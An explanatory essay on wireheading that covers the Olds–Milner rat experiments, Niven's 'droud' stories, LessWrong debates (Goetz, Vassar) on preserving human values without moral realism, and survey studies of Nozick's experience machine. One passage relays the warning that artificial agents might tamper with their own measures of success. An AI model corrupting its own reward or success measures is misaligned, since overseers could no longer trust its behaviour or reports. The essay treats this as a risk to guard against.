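# Wireheading and the preservation of human values without an external moral truth

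## What is wireheading, and what would it mean to preserve human values?

Wireheading means getting a reward signal directly, by stimulation, tampering or changing oneself, instead of through whatever normally produces it. A reward signal is the internal quantity, in a brain or a machine, that reinforces behaviour. When it rises, an animal becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. People often, but not always, feel this signal as pleasure. The idea comes from a laboratory at McGill University in Montreal, and the word comes from science fiction. Wireheading now comes up in arguments about what makes a life good, and about whether the things people care about could survive if people could adjust their own satisfaction.

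### The rats and the word

In the early 1950s many psychologists accepted the drive-reduction theory of learning, which held that an animal learns only when something relieves a discomfort such as hunger or pain. James Olds, then a young psychologist at McGill, came to doubt the theory partly because he misread the title of a 1953 talk by Neal Miller, its chief proponent. Olds recalled in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a later article for Caltech's magazine, that he briefly thought Miller had rewarded animals by passing current into their brains. Miller had actually used the current to make them uncomfortable.

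Shortly afterwards, Olds put a rat in an open box, with a wire running from the ceiling to a probe in or near its hypothalamus, a deep brain region that helps regulate hunger and thirst. For reasons he later made fun of, he gave the rat a brief electrical pulse each time it entered one corner. The rat left the corner and came back. After a second pulse it came back sooner, and after a third it stayed. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), he went home that day and announced that he had made a real discovery that would hold up the next morning.

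Peter Milner, a graduate student who had taught Olds the electrode technique, joined him in trying to repeat the effect. This was difficult because some rats with probes close to the original spot avoided the current. The two men therefore began to map the brain, using a small box with a large lever that let each rat stimulate itself. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) announced the finding. Between a quarter and a third of the points that Olds's laboratories eventually tested made rats press at high rates, and only about one in twelve clearly deterred them. Some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption based on a 1956 article by Olds.

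Colleagues reasonably wondered whether the current only agitated the animal, so that it kept hitting the lever by accident in its cramped box, or whether each pulse left something like an itch that the next pulse relieved. Olds tested these explanations with a maze. Hungry rats ran through it faster for current than for food, and they ran without errors first thing in the morning, 24 hours after their last pulse, when no itch could have lasted. In another test, rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever and tolerated four times the shock that a hungry rat will tolerate for food.

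The best-known experiment gave rats 45 minutes a day at a food lever, just long enough to keep them healthy. When the box also held a lever for the current, they gave up food almost entirely, and Olds wrote that they would have starved if the experimenter had not intervened. In popular retellings, the rats often press the lever until they die, which goes beyond his account. These retellings also tend to omit the 45-minute limit, which forced the rats to choose between food and the current.

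Larry Niven, an American science-fiction writer, imagined pleasure stimulation in human beings in his story "The Organleggers", which appeared in *Galaxy* magazine in January 1969 and was later reprinted as "Death by Ecstasy". SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) recounts how a detective, Gil Hamilton, finds an old friend, a former asteroid miner, dead in an armchair. The man starved to death, smiling, while a device in his skull stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain. In the opening pages, which AbeBooks prints under *Death by Ecstasy*, a cord connects the device, which Niven calls a "droud", to a wall socket.

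It is doubtful that the word "wirehead" occurs in that story. In *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a message board thread, one reader looked through the text and found only "current addiction"; the earliest "wirehead" he could find was in another Gil Hamilton story, from 1973. Other posters remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959), but nobody in the thread quoted the passage. It is safer to credit the word to Niven's fiction in general than to the 1969 story.

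In Niven's future, everyone who gets a droud knows that addiction will follow, so people assume that those addicted to the current chose their fate. Hamilton doesn't believe his friend did. He searches the bare room for the keepsakes a miner would have guarded, finds none, and suspects murder. The dead man is smiling, but Hamilton judges by what his friend cared about before the wire.

### Three things under one name

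Writers now use "wireheading" to mean much more than stimulating the brain with electrodes. LessWrong's *Wireheading*, a reference entry on a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, defines it narrowly as the artificial stimulation of the brain to experience pleasure, and broadly as any way of producing "counterfeit utility". Utility is a measure of how good an outcome is by a person's own standards, and counterfeit utility is the good feeling without the thing the person values. The entry's everyday examples include cocaine, cigarettes and gambling.

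The broad sense of "wireheading" conflates three operations that change different things. Suppose a father wants his grown daughter, who lives abroad, to be well, and good news about her pleases him.

He might stimulate the signal by pressing a button that sends a current, which gives him the glow he used to get from good news. He still wants her to be well and knows as much about her as before, but the glow no longer depends on how she is or what he knows.

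He might instead corrupt the sensor or record that produces the signal. He pays a secretary to strike every worrying line from her letters before he opens them, then tries to forget the arrangement. He gets his pleasure in the ordinary way, by reading the letters and believing them, but they are no longer evidence of how she is. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whom the LessWrong contributors quote, warned of what happens when "the subsystems for measuring utility become corrupted". His own example, manipulating the brain's chemistry, is closer to the button than to the letters. The contributors extend his warning to artificial agents, which might tamper with their own measures of success and would need some defence against this.

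He might instead change his values so that they are easy to satisfy. Suppose he takes a drug that makes him stop caring how his daughter is and want only a full cup of tea, which he has. He then has everything he wants, without an electric current or a false letter.

Changing the values themselves causes most of the philosophical difficulty. While the father depends on the button or the doctored letters, something has still gone wrong by his own values. If a neighbour told him that his daughter was ill and that he had arranged not to notice, he would have a reason to throw away the button or dismiss the secretary. Once the drug has changed his values, he has no such reason. Anyone who thinks he has lost something must then judge the loss by some standard other than his present wants, and say what that standard is.

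In practice the operations overlap, because a signal that reinforces behaviour also changes what an animal later seeks. Carol Kornblith, who worked in Olds's laboratory, briefly stimulated rats in the part of an enclosure that they liked least. It often became the part they liked best, and two seconds of current could alter their behaviour for as long as seven days. So a person who tried the wire for one evening, meaning to change nothing else, might have different priorities the next day.

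### What "human values" refers to

To value something is to care about it in a way that guides one's choices and makes its loss matter. People value some things only as a means to something else, as most people value money. They value other things for their own sake, and these are called final values. The father's concern for his daughter is a final value. It is also world-directed, meaning that its object is a state of the world (her being well) rather than his own signal or his belief about her.

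"Human values" is a looser phrase. It may refer to what people do, what they say, or what they would endorse, and these can differ even in ordinary lives. For example, a woman might spend three hours every evening scrolling on her phone but say that her friends matter most to her. If she had a quiet month to think and an accurate account of how she spends her time, she might decide that she would rather see fewer people and take up painting again. A value has a person's reflective endorsement if she accepts it after informed and careful thought.

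Each of these readings has problems. Conduct includes habit, addiction and error, and judged by conduct alone, a starving rat that keeps pressing the lever values the lever most. What people say includes politeness and flattering self-description. Reflective endorsement filters out much of this, but nobody can observe it directly, and the outcome may depend on whom the woman talked to, what she read first and when she decided she had thought enough. It is still the closest reading to what people hope to preserve when they want their values to last, since few people want their bad habits to last.

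Preserving human values means ensuring that what people care about now still guides action in the future. Values can still change in ways those people would accept, so preserving them differs from freezing them. A perfect archive of what people cared about in 2026 would not preserve their values if nobody were left who acted on it.

Allowing values to change matters at least as much. If a European government in 1780 had found a way to fix its subjects' values permanently, it would have preserved a widespread tolerance of slavery along with love of children and loyalty to friends. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who called for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women, based his ethics on suffering. His readers already cared about the suffering of people close to them, so those he persuaded could see the change in their views as following from their own concerns. Fixing people's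 values would have prevented that change, and it would have thwarted those who wanted to know whether they were treating others unjustly.

In the definition, the people who must accept a change in values are those who hold the current values, before the change happens. The father happily accepts his new values once the drug has worked, and if that were enough, every successful rewriting of anyone's values would pass. Under the present-values standard, we judge a future by the values held now, even if that future includes a change in them.

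### Moral truth and pleasure

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values or would value. A realist may hold, for instance, that tormenting a dog for fun is wrong, and that it would still be wrong if every human came to enjoy watching it and no amount of reflection would change their minds.

Moral anti-realists deny this. An anti-realist may hate the tormenting just as much and work just as hard to stop it, but she thinks its wrongness has no source outside attitudes like hers. She can also condemn the imagined world of dog-tormentors, but she does so from her own standpoint and doesn't think its inhabitants have overlooked a fact. Anti-realists disagree about what moral claims are. Some think they express attitudes, and some think they are attempts to state facts that always fail. Others think moral claims can be true, but only because of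 the valuer's own attitudes. This last view counts as anti-realism on the definition above because it denies that any moral truth is independent of the valuer.

Naturalist moral realists hold that moral facts are facts about the natural world, and some tie those facts to human nature. The British philosopher Philippa Foot compared good character in a person to good roots in an oak, because each is something a member of the species needs to live well as that kind of thing, whatever anyone thinks of it. On a view like hers, if a drug made a man stop caring about his children, he would be defective as a human being, however content he was. Critics question whether moral facts tied so closely to human needs are independent enough for the view to count as realism.

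Hedonism about value is the view that pleasure alone is good in itself and pain alone is bad in itself. Realists and anti-realists can both hold it, because it concerns what is good and not where goodness comes from. Hedonists have the least reason to object to wireheading, at least if the electrical current brings pleasure and not merely an urge for more current. The LessWrong contributors picture a civilisation of wireheads in perfect bliss, fed by robots, with no art, love or scientific discovery. They plainly think most of what matters has gone, but a strict hedonist has to reply that nothing good in itself is missing.

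Someone who wants to preserve human values but denies that any moral truth exists outside them seems to have little reason to object when people satisfy those values by stimulating their brains with a wire, or rewrite them so that anything will satisfy them. Believing in an external moral truth provides a reason to object, but it may also require giving up human values wherever they differ from that truth.

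## Why is it hard to reject wireheading without believing in a moral truth?

Suppose the father refuses the button because he would feel its glow however his daughter was doing. A sceptic can ask why her health matters, if not for the glow it gives him. He might answer that it matters whatever anyone feels about it, which is roughly what a moral realist believes. Or he might answer that it matters because he cares about her. The sceptic will then reply that a drug could make him care about a full cup of tea instead. Someone who rejects both moral realism and wireheading will be uncomfortable with either answer.

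### The dilemma in steps

Written out in full, the sceptic's argument runs like this:

1. What a person finally values is either her own reward signal or something other than the signal.
2. If she values the signal, wireheading gives her what she values, and she has no ground for refusing it.
3. If she values something else, the signal matters only as an indication of that thing, and she owes an account of what makes the thing valuable.
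4. Either her own valuing makes it valuable, or something independent of anyone's valuing does.
5. If her own valuing makes it valuable, then rewriting her values to suit the world is as good as changing the world to suit her values, and she has no ground for refusing the rewriting.
6. If something independent makes it valuable, there is a moral truth, and she ought to follow it in preference to human values wherever the two differ.
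7. So she must either accept some form of wireheading or be ready to give up human values.

This list is reconstructed from arguments made separately by LessWrong contributors, who did not all favor the same conclusion. Some of them accept the second step without regret. One wrote that if getting something he "wanted" brought no rewarding feeling, he would assume he had predicted badly rather than conclude that he valued the thing for its own sake.

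Most people will find the fifth step the strangest, but another contributor defended it. The contributor argued that if nothing outside us validates our values, we can make the world better by our own standards in two ways, by changing the world or by changing the standards. We strongly prefer to change the world, but that preference is one more value, and we could change it too. Someone who changed it thoroughly enough would end up like a blissfully happy rock, satisfied with the universe as it is.

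The sixth step comes from *Only humans can have human values* (2010) by Phil Goetz, a LessWrong contributor. Goetz also posed a separate dilemma about a proposal to build an artificial intelligence that would carry human values into the far future. He argued that the plan fails whether or not a moral truth exists. If one exists, we should use it instead of human values. If none exists, we are left with human values, which nobody can define unambiguously apart from human beings and their surroundings.

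In his replies to readers, he lists wireheading among the value systems that "we revile yet can't prove wrong". He consoles himself that such systems are evolutionary dead ends. But that only predicts which creatures will leave descendants, and it gives people who don't already care about leaving any no reason to reject wireheading.

### Goetz's argument

Goetz begins with geometry, which he thinks philosophers have taken as their model since Plato. In geometry all the content lies in the propositions, and a proof is equally good in whatever order someone applies the rules. If the mind works the same way, a person's values are a list of statements, and her habits of reasoning and reacting are only tools, good or bad, for acting on that list. One could then copy the list, give it to a better reasoner in a different world, and expect the same values to guide action there.

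He replies that no brain keeps such a list separate from its machinery. If a moth steers by holding a constant angle to the moon, that could be a belief about the moon, a preference about it, or just a motor program. A child who snatches her hand from a hot stove might value not getting burned and believe that hot things burn, or she might simply dislike touching hot things. The movement might also be a spinal reflex that doesn't depend on her brain.

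Goetz also retells a story he calls "allegedly true" about a psychology professor who paced while he lectured on conditioning. His students agreed to lean forward when he moved left and to look bored when he moved right. By the end of the semester he was giving the entire lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. He had no belief that the corner was a good place to stand. Goetz thinks there is no right answer to whether the professor had a bias towards the left, a preference for attentive students, or a preference that became a bias when he kept standing there for a new class.

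Whether a reward signal leads to a benefit also depends on the environment, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence whose essays shaped LessWrong, explains in *Thou Art Godshatter*. An animal cannot foresee that a child who eats fatty food now will live through the winter, so natural selection produced brains that generate a reward signal for eating fat. That signal was correlated with survival and reproduction in the conditions of the time. When conditions change, animals can go on liking fat even if eating it no longer helps them survive or reproduce.

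Someone who wants to preserve the value must then say whether it was what the organism likes or what the liking evolved for. A simple rule would always favour one or the other, but Goetz's cases show that ordinary judgement follows neither rule.

| Case | What people like | What the liking evolved for | Which one most people would side with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with contraception | Sex | Having children | The liking |
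| Sugar, fat and salt | The taste | Good nutrition | The evolved purpose |
| Friendly robot snakes | Keeping away from anything that moves like a snake | Avoiding venom | The evolved purpose |

Few people think a couple who use contraception are mistaken about what they want, even though the enjoyment of sex evolved to serve reproduction. But anyone who consistently sides with what people like over the purpose it evolved to serve must also treat the craving for sugar as a true human value and the fear of snakes as worth preserving, even in a world where the only snakes are friendly machines. Goetz adds that men naturally enjoy hitting strangers with sticks, which we dismiss as a leftover from defending the tribe. He asks what principle lets us dismiss that but keep sex with a condom. Always siding with what we like would also make self-improvement impossible, because it defines us as we are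 now as the best we could be.

Catholic teaching, as Goetz describes it, follows the opposite rule. It holds that the underlying purpose of sex expresses God's will and so matters more than people's liking for it. Most people reject its conclusion about contraception but accept the same kind of reasoning about sugar.

From this he concludes that a value "consists of declarative knowledge, algorithms, and environment, taken together". If any of these changes, it is no longer the same value. There is therefore no definite answer to what a human value would recommend in a very different mind or world, and the range of possible answers widens as the difference grows.

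Goetz rejects the idea that people who agree about contraception and sugar are following a rule nobody has yet put into words, because their agreement is local to their time and culture. Homer's Hector, for example, prays that his son will bring home the bloody spoils of a man he has killed. Goetz argues that tolerance and dislike of violence have changed more than any other human values, yet modern people treat them as the foundation. He pictures preferences as a large network that can settle into many stable arrangements, including a Catholic one, a Nazi one and a modern tolerant one, and the right answers look obvious to people inside each. His history is sweeping, and his suggestion that men fought the First World War for fun deserves little weight. But his point about the network depends only on the fact that intelligent people in other times settled on very different values and felt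 just as sure of them.

A network of statements can still be checked against something outside itself. Nineteenth-century mathematicians showed that several geometries are equally consistent. Mathematics doesn't single out one of them as true, but a physicist can ask which one fits our universe. Goetz asks whether values can be checked against the world in the same way. He says claims about what a given person values can be true or false if we confine them to how she behaves in her own surroundings. Values that hold for everyone would need starting points such as "existence is better than non-existence". He finds this example hard to dispute but notes that Buddhists dispute it.

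If such values exist, he says, we should use them whenever we can discern them. He hardly argues for this, perhaps because he takes it to follow from what a moral truth is. Someone who knows she ought to do something can't treat that knowledge as one opinion among many. But he also says that a believer in moral truth shouldn't be searching for human values in the first place, which is too strong. A realist might study what people care about as imperfect evidence of what is right, though she would still have to discard human values where she found them mistaken.

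### Whether Goetz thinks we value the signal

Goetz denies that people value pleasant feelings as such. He grants that nearly everyone thinks pleasure good and pain bad, but says that arguments about values are never about whose feelings are better. Nobody, he argues, will devote a life to ensuring that beings a million years from now dislike castor oil and enjoy chocolate. He also considers someone who enjoys helping a bird with a broken wing. He doubts that there is a special feeling for helping small animals, and thinks it more likely that a long chain of inferences connects the act to a general-purpose pleasant feeling. In his view, people want to preserve the tendency to help rather than the feeling.

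So Goetz would not accept that we value the signal itself, or the half of the dilemma that depends on that claim. His evidence is thin, however, because many people do devote their lives to relieving pain, which is a feeling. The bird is a better example because it shows that a person might care about many different things that all produce the same reward signal.

Goetz's account of value also applies to the father, though Goetz doesn't work out how. If a value includes the machinery and the surroundings, then a current that bypasses the daughter changes the father's value, and so does a secretary who doctors her letters or a drug that makes him care about tea instead of her. But by the same definition he would lose his old values by moving to a city or learning to reason more carefully, so the definition gives him no reason to refuse the wire in particular. Goetz later concluded that anyone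 who holds this view and also clings to human values can't call systematic human mistakes errors. A reader replied that people can still recognise and avoid plain mistakes, such as misjudging an unreliable screening test, but granted that values are a harder problem.

### What his readers replied

A reader who signs as wuwei saw nothing wrong with always siding with the organism. A liking for sugar can be a real human value even if people value their health more, so they can eat less cake without calling the craving an error. The sugar case therefore loses much of its force as a reason to side with evolution, which has no wishes anyway. It requires only a person who wants two things and cares more about one of them.

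Goetz answered that he had said much the same, except that he thinks a value is outweighed by the entire settled network of values rather than by any single one, and that other networks would settle differently. They disagree less than it first appears, because both think people resolve such conflicts from within their own values. But wuwei is content with this, while Goetz thinks it is circular.

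The reply creates a danger of its own. To specify what the organism likes, wuwei observed that people enjoy diet cola almost as much as the sugared kind, to the extent that the sweetener tastes like sugar. They therefore like the taste. One could go further and drop the food, valuing only the experience of seeming to eat it. Many people would accept that about cola. But if the father reasons the same way about his daughter, he will conclude that he likes the warm feeling and doesn't need her.

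Goetz had also found it odd that an artificial intelligence built to preserve human values would need to like sugary and fatty food. Michael Vassar, another reader, replied that it should instead like it when we experience those tastes, along with whatever else we enjoy, since a guardian can look after someone's pleasures without sharing them.

Goetz replied that he had meant machines with human values of their own, which he considered a much safer plan. He asked why anyone would want a guardian to keep all of history populated by people so much like us, and called it "a tragic waste of a universe". He compared giving people impulses, and then arranging for the effort they spend on them to achieve nothing, to building a car with extra controls that aren't connected to anything. These complaints depend on a standard by which a varied universe is better than a comfortable human one. In another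 exchange, he said he was comfortable asserting that "complexity is good" and letting this override his own final values. Goetz thus chose the option in his own dilemma that gives up human values where they conflict with something more important.

Wireheading also came up in connection with Vassar's guardian. Vassar had mentioned that a friendly machine would provide experiences such as eating ice cream, and Goetz asked whether a button that produced the experience would do. "Naturally," Vassar said. Goetz said he would call that wireheading. Nancy Lebovitz thought the word applied only if the button became a person's primary value, and that if it stayed subordinate to other things, it was no different from any other fun. Goetz asked what made a value primary, and whether an hour with the button was then comparable to an hour at a concert. If Lebovitz is right, the problem with wireheading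 is what it displaces, and someone who objects to it must be able to say what that is and why it should come first.

Goetz pressed the demand for a rule further in a later post, *Human errors, human values*. Most of his readers had agreed that the desire to punish criminals is an error wherever a painless and cheaper way of preventing crime exists, since that desire evolved to prevent crime. He observed that sexual desire evolved for reproduction, which people could also achieve more efficiently than by going to bars every evening for ten years, and asked whether they should erase that desire too. He concluded that there is no point in trying to design machines that encode human values until someone has a general procedure for telling values from errors.

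One reader proposed such a procedure, based on symmetry. If we react differently to two cases that are alike in every way we think matters, one of the reactions is an error, and we must choose which to endorse for both. For example, people who would divert a runaway trolley to save lives, but would not divert a subway car, should pick one answer for both cases. The political philosopher John Rawls used a larger symmetry when he asked people to design a society without knowing who they would be in it.

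This is the most useful reply in either thread because it shows how a person could discover an error in her values without consulting a moral truth. But symmetry does not determine which reaction she should keep, or which differences between cases matter. The reader admitted this, saying we choose how to prioritize our symmetries and our intuitions. Someone who treats punishment and sex differently will say that punishment hurts people and sex with contraception usually doesn't. She is right to mention this difference, which matters because she already cares about people getting hurt.

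### Could every state be a wirehead state?

*Zombie existential angst?*, a post on LessWrong, presents a more disturbing version of the worry. As a child, its writer quickly answered the thought that nothing really matters by reasoning that this wouldn't matter either, and that "If I choose to hold something as important, I can't be wrong." Years later, the writer tried to argue honestly by repairing an opponent's case before attacking it, and began to suspect that a bad argument for despair might contain the parts of a good one.

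The repaired argument is about whether our values are consistent with one another and with what is possible. It doesn't rely on values lacking an outside foundation, though the writer had long accepted that they lack one. The writer imagines a creature that values spending its life enjoying broccoli, but doesn't like broccoli and can't change either the vegetable or itself. Nothing it can do will get it what it values. The fear is that human values might "eat themselves from the inside out" in a similar way. The principle by which we reject wireheading as not what we really want might, if we applied it consistently, lead us to reject everything else as well.

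The post does not state the principle, but we can supply one. Suppose we reject the button because the father's satisfaction comes from how his brain is arranged and not from anything good in itself. On an anti-realist view, the same is true when he reads a truthful letter saying that his daughter is well. He is glad because evolution and his upbringing arranged his brain so that her health would make him glad. The button and the truthful letter would then differ only in what arranged his brain and when, and every satisfying state would be a wirehead state.

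That reasoning depends on how broad the principle is. Under a narrower one, satisfaction would be counterfeit when it presents something false as true. The father's satisfaction from the doctored letters would then be counterfeit, and so would his satisfaction from the button if he mistook the pleasure for good news. His gladness at the truthful letter would not be counterfeit, even if it has a long history in the evolution of mammals, because she is well, as the letter says.

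The narrow principle doesn't condemn the drug, however, because after the drug the father wants a full cup of tea and correctly believes that he has one. To condemn the drug, he needs a further principle. If he says that his new values are worthless because something merely put them into him, he has returned to the wide principle, which condemns his old values too. An anti-realist therefore needs a reason to reject valuing the cup of tea that isn't also a reason to reject valuing the daughter.

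Several readers of the post tried to remove the fear instead. One suggested asking why the claim that nothing matters should affect us emotionally, when it seems to imply that nothing deserves an emotional response. That is a fair reply to despair, but it doesn't help the father choose between his daughter and the tea. Another reader thought the broccoli creature was impossible because valuing something is the same as liking it. The writer replied that a person can value doing good without enjoying it. If so, a creature's values can conflict with what it is able to enjoy, and the broccoli creature is at least conceivable.

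It doesn't follow that human beings resemble it. The writer knew that a recent disappointment had made the worry worse, offered no proof either way, and, after some practice putting the fear into words, no longer thought it likely to mean much. Humans also have many values, so when one proves impossible to satisfy, others usually remain. The post still leaves the requirement that an objection to wireheading must not also condemn every other life.

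### Premises that a reply could deny

- **People finally value only the reward signal.** Goetz denies this. Someone who agrees with him must also show that a value which a person learned through reward can be about something other than the reward.
- **The father owes an account of what makes his daughter's health valuable.** He could say that explanation stops with his caring about her, as Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of artificial intelligence, does for his own values in *Response to nostalgebraist*, where he accepts a critic's charge that on such a view a jewel is precious only because someone has put it in the jewel-box.
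- **If value depends on valuing, any rewritten valuer's verdict is as good as the present one.** The father might judge the drug by the values he holds before he takes it.
- **People can tell values from errors only if they have one rule that settles every case.** Many people manage without a complete rule, by weighing one value against another and correcting inconsistencies as they find them.
- **Whatever principle condemns the wire must condemn every satisfaction that has a cause in the brain.** A narrower principle spares the truthful letter, though it needs help with the tea.
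- **A moral truth would require people to give up human values.** A naturalist like Foot, who ties moral truth to what human beings need in order to live well, can reply that the two will not come far apart. Others would refuse to obey such a truth, as the writer of *Zombie existential angst?* did when a reader imagined particles that make things valuable.

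## Do people want anything besides pleasant experience?

The sceptic suspects that people want only pleasant experience, and that children, friends and great novels are just the sources of it they have found so far. Philosophers have tested this by asking people what they would choose if they could have pleasant experience without needing anything else. Neuroscientists have tested it less directly, by studying animals and patients who seemed to want things more than they enjoyed them.

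### Nozick's machine

The best-known thought experiment on the subject is in *The Experience Machine*, by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974). He imagined a tank in which neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or getting to know a new friend. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While in the tank, you would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

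Robert Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into a machine that could give us any experience we wanted, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone who had floated in a tank for years would be neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

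Nozick then imagined other machines to supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn us into the sort of person we wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result we would have produced. He suspected we would still object, because these machines would be living our lives for us.

In 1989 Nozick revised his experience machine thought experiment to isolate one question: "Do only our internal feelings matter to us?" In this version, the machine runs for the rest of your life, you forget having entered it, and friendly beings from another galaxy look after it. He ruled out comparisons with a life of torture and worries about whether anyone could build such a machine.

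The machine both stimulates the brain, like the father's button, and deceives, like the secretary's doctored letters. Nozick's other example involves only deception. A man takes pride in his art, but his friends and the critics are pretending to admire it. His wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out, and his life feels wonderful. Few of us would want our own children to live such a life. Nozick says that the man doesn't merely want to take pleasure in these things: "he wants them to be so". His enjoyment depends on believing that his children love him, so what he wants is their love.

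Nozick also makes a larger claim, that connection with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that this is why we desire it. An anti-realist can't accept that, but she needs only the smaller claim that people want some things other than experiences. Philosophers who use the machine to refute hedonism need more. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, present these philosophers' argument as an inference to the best explanation. Life in the machine would feel much better, yet most reasonable people say they prefer reality even when they set aside their responsibilities to others, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* adds the remaining step, that the best explanation for reality mattering to so many people is that it really is valuable.

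### What people choose

For decades philosophers assumed that almost everyone would refuse to plug into the experience machine. Felipe De Brigard doubted that a love of reality explained the refusal, so he asked students whether they would leave a simulated life. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the scenario in his 2010 paper, *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* A man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you. De Brigard told some students nothing about their real lives. He told a second group that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

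In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave first-year marketing and philosophy students Nozick's own scenario, which De Brigard had not used. Weijers also tried to write a version with fewer distractions. In it, a stranger named Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine without noticing, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. He must now choose permanently between the machine and reality, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring any effect on his family and friends.

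*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) kept the Boris scenario but made the two lives equally happy, and stated this repeatedly in the wording. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with less disruptive options, including an "experience pill" that makes a person feel much better without changing how she perceives the world.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, later offered people a permanent place in a "personal" machine, where they would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people but nobody real. A second group read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines.

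| Survey and respondents | What they could choose | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine, knowing nothing about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine, with prison as the real life | 87% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine, with riches in Monaco as the real life | 50% |
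| Weijers, 77 students | The machine for Boris, who would enjoy it far more | 54.5% |
| Rowland, 81 online workers | The machine for Boris, who would be equally happy in reality | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the experience pill | 53% |
| Weijers, 140 online workers | Enter a personal machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 online workers | Enter a personal machine after family and friends have entered theirs | 68% |

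De Brigard's groups were so small that one student accounts for the whole difference between his Monaco version and the version that said nothing about real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent of his students chose reality, but that figure is from the prison version, where three out of 24 students wanted to leave. His main finding held up in the one later attempt recorded in FORRT's catalogue of replications, by Florian Cova and colleagues in 2018 (see the entry *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*).

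The sample size for Weijers's Boris story also needs correcting. Rowland reports 82 students, but no whole number of students out of 82 rounds to 54.5 per cent. Forty-two out of 77 does, and 77 is the number in Weijers's own notes.

### What status quo bias explains

De Brigard thought his students valued the life they already had, whether or not it was real. Psychologists call this status quo bias, a tendency to favour an option because it is how things already are. The effect is well supported in general, and *Revisiting status quo bias* reproduced it in three of four classic decision problems, using two experiments with more than 300 people each. If this bias makes people stay in a machine they are already in, it may also make them refuse to enter one, and their refusal would then be weak evidence of how much they value reality.

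Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine. By his later figures, it is only part of the explanation. The share of people choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the Boris story than in Nozick's scenario. Weijers attributed 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to Boris's having already lived half his life in each place. About a third of the people who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored the scenario and had nothing to do with reality or the status quo, such as the worry that the machine might break down.

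Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence that philosophical training doesn't make people better at following the thought experiment's instructions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, among participants who preferred reality, imaginative failures affected 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

So the 84 per cent who refused Nozick's machine are not a reliable measure of how much people value reality, but this doesn't show that people want only pleasure. A student who wanted only pleasure, and who expected to enjoy a rich life in Monaco more than his present one, would leave the machine, yet half of De Brigard's students stayed. Perhaps they doubted that riches would make them happier. But if they stayed to keep their own life, with its familiar people and unfinished plans, they too wanted something besides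 pleasure.

Nebel (2015) argues in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value* that such a preference is sometimes fully rational, and discusses the view that we have reason to favour valuable things that already exist over possible replacements. For example, a woman who won't exchange her old dog for a slightly friendlier one is not making a mistake.

De Brigard's reversal also changed more than the status quo. In 2011, the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that students who left the machine would lose all their relationships. Weijers accepts that this may have exaggerated the apparent bias, though he thinks some bias would remain. In another version, De Brigard told students that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent said they would stay. Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, stressing that they would have to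 start again, and 71 per cent said they would stay.

Rowland's survey is the most useful here because it made life in the machine and real life equally happy. In the original Boris story, the machine offered far more enjoyment than reality, so people who valued both could choose it without thinking that only enjoyment mattered, just as someone can take a better-paid job without thinking that only money matters. In Rowland's version, 73 of 81 people chose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or still believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

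The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the survey badly flawed because respondents couldn't say that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. The survey should have offered that answer, but people with no preference ought to have divided roughly evenly between the other two, and when Rowland asked for explanations, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Another objection is that respondents gave up no pleasure by choosing the real life in this version, so someone nearly certain that only pleasure counts might still choose it in case she is wrong. The result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but that weight may be small.

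Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that people may prefer the real life on moral grounds, because it does some good for others. This objection matters if the question is what makes a life go well for the person living it, so the surveys tried to exclude moral answers. Some respondents gave them anyway. One philosopher in Löhr's study wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". That answer doesn't count as a judgement about the philosopher's own well-being, but it is direct evidence that someone wants something besides pleasant experience, and the father would say the same about his daughter.

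Weijers's 2018 survey suggests that other people matter more to respondents than reality in general does. He told respondents to ignore the effect on their families, yet the share who would enter an experience machine rose by 26 points when the scenario put those families in machines of their own. Hedonism could also explain the rise, because a real life without family or friends would be lonely, and someone who cared only about how life felt would have more reason to leave it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

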